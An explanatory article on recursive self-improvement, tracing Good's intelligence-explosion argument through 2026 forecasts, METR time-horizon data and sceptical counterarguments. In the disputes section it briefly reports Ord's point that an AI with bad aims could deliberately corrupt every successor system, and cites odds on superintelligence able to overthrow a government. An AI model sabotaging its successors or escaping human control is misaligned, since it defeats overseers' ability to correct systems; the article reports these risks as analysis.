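# Recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk: when it could begin, and whether a current AI model could start it

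## What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at that work than the one before. It is called recursive because the process repeats, with each improved system building the next. Some researchers fear that AI systems could far exceed human ability this way before people had time to test, understand or control them. Others doubt that it will happen at all, and even people who agree on the facts disagree about whether it has already started.

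### Good's argument and the later term

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, outlined the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, it could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. This could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it.

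Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers tend to cut when they quote him. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer to right about the years before such a machine, when he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines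 in very close partnership.

The argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the steps stay large or come quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, as Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. If it doesn't, improvement can slow and stop. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If programmers run it on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

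The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came into use decades after Good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, did much to popularise it. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) uses it to define a "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected the process to be abrupt. According to a summary of his 2008 post on the subject, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (shoot upwards) when turned on itself. He thought progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome.

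Yampolskiy distinguished recursive self-improvement from self-modification and from ordinary self-improvement. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A program that tunes its own settings improves, but usually hits diminishing returns. A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory for a system would not count, but a system that engineered a faster kind of memory would qualify. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

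For a long time, only specialists used the phrase. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it "erupted on social media" after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on its own use of AI in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Under this definition, one model does the work of a whole company to produce another model, rather than editing its own code.

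### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. It is built on a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers first assemble data, mostly text from the internet, along with demonstrations by human experts and a growing amount of material generated by other models. In the training run, software repeatedly feeds this data through the network and adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the data well. A run can last three months or more and uses enormous amounts of compute, the computing hardware and time on it needed to train and run AI models.

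After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant or a researcher until it has gone through post-training. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes the method behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. When an attempt succeeds, training makes that kind of output more likely. Coding is the skill that developers can train most easily this way, and they need it to make the next model because AI models are themselves built out of code. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, warns that a model that does well on checkable tasks may still lack other abilities that research requires.

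Researchers also run experiments, usually at small scale, to try out a new mix of data or a change to the training method. They then have to guess whether the benefit will carry over to the full run. Evaluators test the finished model for what it can do and how it misbehaves.

Anthropic divides the work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. AI systems now do much of this. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and an automated reviewer was checking every proposed change for bugs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Anthropic reported that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained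 in its ability to choose goals.

People in the field call the missing ability research taste, meaning judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic illustrates the difference with the stages of a human career. A new employee gets a fixed task, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out how to reach it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

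A common measure of progress along this path is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR introduced. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, whether the model itself needs ten minutes or a day. Horizons grew from minutes to many hours between 2024 and 2026. Because somebody else chooses the tasks, the time horizon is better evidence of a model's ability to carry out work than of its taste in choosing what to work on.

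### A ladder of stages

Several distinct situations lie between a chatbot that suggests a line of code and Good's intelligence explosion, and much of the argument about recursive self-improvement comes from treating them as the same.

| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Suggest code, answer questions, look for errors | Nearly all of the work |
| Execution | Carry out engineering jobs and experiments that people specify | Choose the goals and judge the results |
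| Direction | Also choose the problems and the experiments | Supervise, and decide how much compute to commit |
| Autonomous succession | Design, train and test the next model from start to finish | At most, oversee and verify |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Make progress keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute | Possibly a fixed share of the work |
| Intelligence explosion | Compress years of progress into months or less | Uncertain |

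AI research automation is the move from assistance to succession, as AI systems take over the engineering and research that produce AI systems. It is a matter of degree, and a laboratory can be at the execution stage for code while still at the assistance stage for deciding what its next model should be.

Unlike the rows above them, the bottom two rows of the table measure pace, and what they describe could happen first. The usual definition of self-sustaining acceleration rules out growth in the human workforce but allows people to stay involved. A company could keep the same few hundred researchers, let them choose every research direction, and still speed up year after year because its AI systems kept improving. Conversely, an AI system might build its successor with no human help, but the successor might be only a little better, and the one after that hardly better at all.

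*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of the fastest form of recursive self-improvement. Its authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition covers speed but not how intelligent the resulting systems are. According to the paper, an explosion driven by software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration. But acceleration can sustain itself and still be too mild to count as an explosion.

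Some of the public disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun is about which stages the term covers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses it broadly, for anything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. By that definition it began years ago, and Ord's examples include a 2016 project in which AI found better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks run on. By Anthropic's definition, it has not begun. Yampolskiy's view was somewhere in between. He regarded human scientists building better AI with ever better software tools as a limited version of "indirect" recursive improvement, but hesitated to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves were not improving.

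People who say recursive self-improvement has already begun usually mean execution, while those who say it is years away usually mean autonomous succession or an explosion, so both can be right. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is, which is a good question to ask of either claim. At present, the "self" is a whole company, including its staff, models and hardware.

AI research in late 2026 fits the execution stage, and in places it has begun to enter the direction stage. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision, which was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. The share rose steeply but was still a minority of the work, and the humans providing that supervision still contributed research taste. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation had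 not reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

### Why software can move faster than hardware

AI systems can improve AI in two ways. They can help design better chips, which they already do to some extent, or they can improve the software side (data, algorithms, code and the way research is run). The two differ mainly in how long it takes for an improvement to produce a better AI system that can work on the next one.

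Ord calls the time needed to go once round the self-improvement loop the generation time, and argues that it matters as much as the size of each improvement. It varies with what is being improved. A better training method can go into the next experiment the same afternoon, and an improved model can join the research almost as soon as it exists. A better chip design takes years to have an effect, because a factory has to make the chips and someone has to build and power a data centre to hold them.

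Software loops also have delays. If every new generation needs a three-month training run, there can be no more than about four generations a year, however capable the AI researchers are. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving one model repeatedly through post-training, but nobody has shown how much improvement that would produce.

The software route alarms some researchers because of how much labour existing machines could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate the amount. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.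 Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation depends on AI systems that match top researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, and no such systems exist yet. It also devotes the whole supply to automated researchers, leaving nothing for customers. But even a small fraction would be an enormous workforce, and it would grow without new chips because every gain in efficiency lets the same hardware run more copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether so many researchers could find enough useful work with limited compute for their experiments is contested.

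### What is in dispute

People disagree most visibly about timing. Anthropic holds that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American for its coverage of Anthropic's report that the talk was a "hype train" that the big AI companies were all boarding. The timing depends partly on which model could start the process. It might take a system that nobody has trained yet, or an existing one might be enough if its developer gave it sufficient compute and freedom. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because companies use their strongest systems for their own research first, a practice known as internal deployment, and much of the automation could happen before anyone else saw it.

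Whether the loop would run, and how fast, depends on whether AI labour grows faster than improvements get harder to find. The danger depends partly on that speed, since a slower loop would leave people more time to notice problems, and partly on Good's neglected condition that the machine be docile. Ord points out that a single AI system with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

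Another question is who should be allowed to use a model that might start recursive self-improvement. Outside access means use by anyone other than the developer, whether through a product, a paid interface or a vetted programme. A developer that refuses outside access may prevent a rival or a criminal from starting their own self-improvement loop. But it also reserves the model's most consequential use, building the next model, for the people with the strongest commercial reasons to continue.

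## The case that it could begin within a year or two

Several well-informed people expect AI systems to take over AI research before 2030, and a few think it could happen in 2027. People quote these forecasts as predictions of recursive self-improvement, but the forecasters have different events in mind. Some mean a demonstration in which a small model trains a slightly better small model, while others mean an AI that outdoes every human expert, which could come years later.

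### What each forecaster predicts

In *Automating AI Research*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" (research and development) by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so the forecast is about what AI will be able to do. A company could own such a system and still have people choose every experiment. Clark also thinks someone could demonstrate a model training its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He is sure of this only for models below the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and depend on many people working very hard. He did not expect it in 2026.

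Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at practically everything) was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years off, and "possibly only a couple of months away". He expects automated AI research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

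Chan and colleagues are more guarded. They cite "tentative extrapolations" according to which AI systems will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This forecast covers how large a project an AI can finish, but not who chooses the project. They add that people should take seriously the possibility of even full automation within that time.

The shortest forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement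 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Both call the extrapolation naive, and neither gives it a probability.

Two others did give probabilities. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the odds that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, puts on superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gave his in a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

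| Forecaster | Event | By when | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A model, probably below the frontier, trains its successor from start to finish | Within a year or two | No number |
| Clark | An AI system exists that could plausibly build its successor unaided | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take experts months | Mid-2028 | No number |
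| Patel | AI equals the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | No number |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | 2030 | No number |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | Late 2027 | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |

Chan and colleagues' forecast requires only the execution stage, extended to very long jobs. Clark's 60% estimate is for autonomous succession, and Kokotajlo's forecast requires a full intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues could easily be right even if Kokotajlo is wrong, but it is hard to see how the reverse could be true.

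The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Clark co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both his forecast and that paper rely on METR's time horizons. Patel, Cotra and Mowshowitz all draw on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group behind *AI 2027* calling the time-horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If the time-horizon graph is misleading, several of these forecasts would go wrong for the same reason.

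### Why AI research might go first

The argument starts with the length of the jobs that AI can finish, which Clark puts at about 30 seconds for the best models in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. AI researchers spend much of their day on jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and these are already within reach. If the growth continues, longer jobs will follow. Clark also cites benchmarks for coding and research skills. On SWE-Bench, which uses real problems from public software projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. He concedes that every benchmark has flaws and bases his case on the fact that they all moved in the same direction.

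AI research is also better suited to AI than most other work is. It happens almost entirely on computers and, as Chan and colleagues note, has many clear measures of success. The companies that want to automate it know it better than other kinds of work because they do it themselves.

Patel makes this point by analogy with mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward) in 88 hours. Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also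 argues that the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mostly want understanding and get little from a list of settled conjectures alone, while AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain it.

This is a good reply to Ord, but the analogy has a weak point. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little compute, whereas it can check a new training method only by training a model with it. AI research can still be checked, but results from small experiments may not hold for a frontier model, so checking the most important ideas takes a great deal of compute.

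Clark thinks AI research doesn't need much originality. As he describes it, researchers take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most of the rest is what he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. So even a fairly uncreative AI could advance the field, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

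Patel thinks that even the transformer was less of a leap than it looks. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen what its central mechanism was good for. A tireless AI system that has read everything might have put the pieces together sooner. But the story can also be read against Patel, because a whole field of clever people had the pieces for two years and still found it hard to pick the combination that mattered.

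When Clark wrote, he did not believe that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, and his best evidence from mathematics was weak. A team had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. The Millennium Prize result came months later, so the evidence that AI can invent such ideas is now stronger. Clark also warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually easy fields for AI to make discoveries in, and later results in mathematics don't settle whether they are.

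Finally, AI companies want to automate their own research, because doing so would give them a large advantage over their rivals. Clark points to OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $500 million to automate AI research. Google DeepMind is the most cautious of the big three in his account, but even it wants to automate alignment research "when feasible". Money and motive do not guarantee results, and a company raising money for a goal has a reason to describe it as close. But the companies' evident interest answers the objection that they would hold back from using AI this way even if it worked.

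These premises make a much stronger case for the automation of engineering than for the automation of research as a whole, as Clark acknowledges. He thinks AI can already automate vast amounts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but finds it unclear how much of the research it will be able to automate.

### METR's November 2026 study

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

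P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon.

By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to affect the estimates. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

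The update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this problem by adding tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a looser figure of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In direct comparisons on coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat skilled people.

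The models were getting better at work that is hard to score, but had further to go. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result bears directly on the forecasts because designing useful evaluations is part of AI researchers' work.

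### Working out the dates

The early dates come from counting how many times the horizon must double to grow from 27 hours to a given target, then multiplying that count by the doubling time.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27-hour horizon, which takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the best public models would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2027. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27-hour horizon. That takes 6.2 doublings, so the models would reach it in autumn 2028. Before 2024, however, horizons doubled only about every seven months. At that pace, the models would reach a working month in mid-2028 and a working year in mid-2030.

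Chan and colleagues' forecast passes this check if the fast trend holds, because the horizon would be around 1,100 hours, or six to seven working months, by mid-2028. On the slow trend, it would be little more than one month, and the forecast would be wrong.

People who hold the early view might say that even the fast trend is too slow, because a constant doubling time leaves out any extra help that better AI gives to AI research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the trend would reach the working year in spring 2028 instead of that autumn. But the doubling time could also lengthen. Some of the recent speed may come from developers moving compute into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a shift they can make only once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns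 that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best model's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra felt the guess was "much too conservative". Clark cites Cotra as thinking that about 100 hours was not an unreasonable expectation. In late November the figure was 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had switched to harder tasks and companies have stronger models they haven't released. Still, Cotra's original forecast looks better than the revised one. At the current pace, going from 27 to 100 hours would take about seven months, which is a large difference when the question is whether recursive self-improvement could begin within a year or two.

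An error in the time horizon itself would affect the dates much less than an error in its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible source of error in the doubling time. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and bend the trend.

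The statistician William Fithian found a different problem. METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) drops that assumption and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the growth in earlier years was easier to achieve than METR's method implies. But on Clark's figures the best models passed 30 minutes in 2024, so this cannot explain the fast pace since then. It does show that the relation between task length and difficulty can change as tasks get longer, and there is hardly any evidence about that relation between 27 and 2,000 hours.

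### From long tasks to research

Even if the dates are right, a horizon of a month means success on only half of month-long tasks. Whether that is enough depends on whether anyone can detect the failures. Three independent attempts at 50% each will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, and if the task is checkable, software can keep the attempt that passes. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a problem once may misread it again. Retrying doesn't help when nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one. A project with five such stages in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time.

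The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If *b* in METR's curve were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 16 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes the most damaging use of this point. It compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies, at 80% success. For the best models of September 2026, Naam reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, a figure that METR did not produce and that is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares benchmark and internal horizons for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times, which are still large.

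He blames the tasks, which must be ones that software can mark as right or wrong. This requirement excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work, even in computer science. A twelve-minute horizon would have to double 9.7 times to reach a working month. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until the second half of 2029. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts require.

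Naam converts scores from another index to METR's scale, which adds guesswork to his figures. Anthropic has not published comparable data and may be well ahead of the other two companies. Real work also includes jobs that nobody could do. If one job in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole factor of 33, but they may explain some of it. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading METR's horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over. It is weaker evidence about how AI would do on the well-specified experiments that make up much of AI research.

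An AI developer could reach full automation with a time horizon far shorter than the total work that goes into a frontier model. A thousand people working on one for half a year put in about a million hours. Taken as a single task, that is 15 doublings from 27 hours, which means mid-2031 on the fast trend, but managers split the work into pieces, most of them short. This assumes that AI systems could also do the splitting, notice when a line of work was failing and recognise a good result. Clark counts management among the skills AI is picking up, since coding products already let one AI agent supervise several others. That shows that AI can hand out work, but choosing the right work takes research taste, and there METR's evaluation-design test is a bad sign. So is a test on real tasks at Epoch AI that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which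 no model met the standard the group sets for its employees.

Patel accepts part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which holds back their productivity, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all office work are wrong. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like office work. Clark's forecast of a small-scale demonstration depends on this much less, because a team could pick a modest target, check the result easily and rerun the whole process whenever it failed.

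## The case that it will come later or stay under human direction

Many people who expect AI to do most of the work of building AI doubt that it will build its own successor any time soon. Some think research will speed up enormously while people continue to choose what to work on. Others think friction will keep the speed-up modest, or delay the dramatic speed-up for a decade or more. The first group expects almost as much turbulence in the next few years as Clark and Patel do.

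### AI does the work and people choose it

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, AI's rapid improvement levels off, perhaps because more data and compute can't produce the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since no ability it can measure has levelled off. In the second, AI systems do most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks development is probably heading this way. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems gain the missing judgement, people move into oversight, and the pace depends largely on the supply of compute. Anthropic finds this plausible if current trends continue, but gives no probability.

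Clark co-wrote the essay a month after Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his forecast for the end of 2028. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it is compatible with the essay, but together they suggest that human direction might last only a couple of years.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, explains why AI could take over routine research before brilliant research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he imagines a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and engineers, where 800 make small improvements to the current kind of model, such as by cleaning training data or speeding up software, and 200 look for new kinds. AI can take over much of the routine work because most of it is writing code and running experiments. It is far worse at coming up with interesting hypotheses or research agendas. Ball asks whether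 it needs that ability, since a brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers could test many more ideas than before.

The small improvements add up. Ball cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the estimate that each company gets about four times as much out of the same compute every year. If automated researchers raised that gain by a fifth, it would be 4.8 times a year, and if they doubled it, 8 times. If it grew in step with a tenfold workforce it would be 40 times, which Ball thinks unlikely. These numbers are closer together than they look, because efficiency gains multiply from one year to the next. The number of years of old-pace progress that fit into one year is

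log(new yearly gain) / log(4)

which comes to 1.1, 1.5 and 2.7 years. So even Ball's extreme case squeezes less than three years of efficiency gains into one, which is barely an intelligence explosion, if it is one at all.

The early camp would answer that these calculations cover a single year, with automated researchers of fixed ability. Better models would be better researchers, so the next year's gain could be larger. Ball doesn't rule that out, and he leaves open what the 200 people looking for new kinds of model might find with so much more help.

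How fast research can go with people in charge depends on how much of it they still have to do. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to its own organisation. If people do a share *h* of the work at the old speed, AI does the rest *s* times faster, and each has to wait for the other, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If humans still do some fraction of the research work, the overall speedup can't exceed one divided by that fraction, however fast AI does the rest. If humans do half the work, research can at most double in speed. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, the limit is a 20-fold speedup, enough to do a year's research in under three weeks, so human direction would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

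A share of 5% is probably too low. People have to understand the last results before they can choose the next experiment, and AI gives them more results to understand. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, made this point in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion among three researchers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had GPT-6 Astra summarise their forecasts for *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). According to that summary, O'Neill expects AI to take 5 to 10 years to make researchers ten times as productive, because they will still have to absorb information and decide what to run next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects it to take about two. However, Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"),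 reports that all three found two years credible, so O'Neill's date is uncertain.

O'Neill also distinguished research whose goal someone can write down in advance from open-ended science, where the hard part is finding the goal. His example, in Zhang's account, is the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, chose instead to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill credits that choice to intuition, and thinks nobody knows whether AI can make a choice like that.

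Anthropic replies that AI may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The comparison is limited because people can judge an explanation of a joke at once but often need years to learn whether a research direction was good, so developers have much less feedback to train on.

Schulman expects people to keep the job of deciding what they want, even if AI does all the technical work. Companies need large post-training teams because somebody has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Unlike a lack of research taste, this need for human judgment would remain however capable the AI became. But it limits work on more capable models less than it limits work on products people like, because a company in a hurry could tell its AI to make the next model better at AI research.

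### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert expects AI to become central to building AI, but with so much friction that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. He says recursive self-improvement requires that models keep producing further models, that each bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and that the process not lose efficiency as it runs.

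Part of the friction is that the research AI can automate is narrow. AI agents can already run experiments that lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen), but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers balance many measures at once and make many ideas work together. In post-training, Lambert says, more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also saw a similar promise during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, when a field called AutoML was supposed to automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job.

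Patel responds to the complaint about measures by arguing that loss on unseen text is the basis of progress in pretraining. He says there are also other hard tests of general ability, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. So an AI that was good only at AI research could still produce models that were better at everything. Patel imagines all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 happening in one year.

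His examples show that a method found on a narrow test can have very wide uses. They are weaker evidence about Lambert's last few per cent, where the difficulty is combining methods that each work alone. The AI that had read nothing after 1700 would be an excellent test but a poor training signal, because it would fail almost every time and researchers would learn little about which change had helped.

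The dispute is also about data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This is useful evidence for the early camp, though it comes from public datasets and does not cover post-training. Lambert (2026) says in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that companies spend heavily on practice tasks for post-training from outside suppliers, some of which have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He thinks much of what they sell is poor but that the faults are fixable.

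Lambert also worries that each extra agent adds less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and somebody has to find them work. A researcher who gains a lot from 3 or 4 agents may gain little more from 30 or 40, and few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Clark expects AI to hand out the tasks, but Lambert thinks AI managers will soon reach the same limit. He had softened this view a little by September, after an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown persuaded him that thousands of agents working on important, measurable problems would bring a large short-term acceleration. He still warned against mistaking the effect of more computing for a self-improvement loop.

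Lambert also points to money and office politics. Agents today find improvements through experiments that cost less than $1 million a day, and he doubts that a company would give AI systems direct control of billions of dollars' worth of compute. Clark would answer that competition pushes companies to do it anyway. Lambert calls this friction minor but thinks it will never go away.

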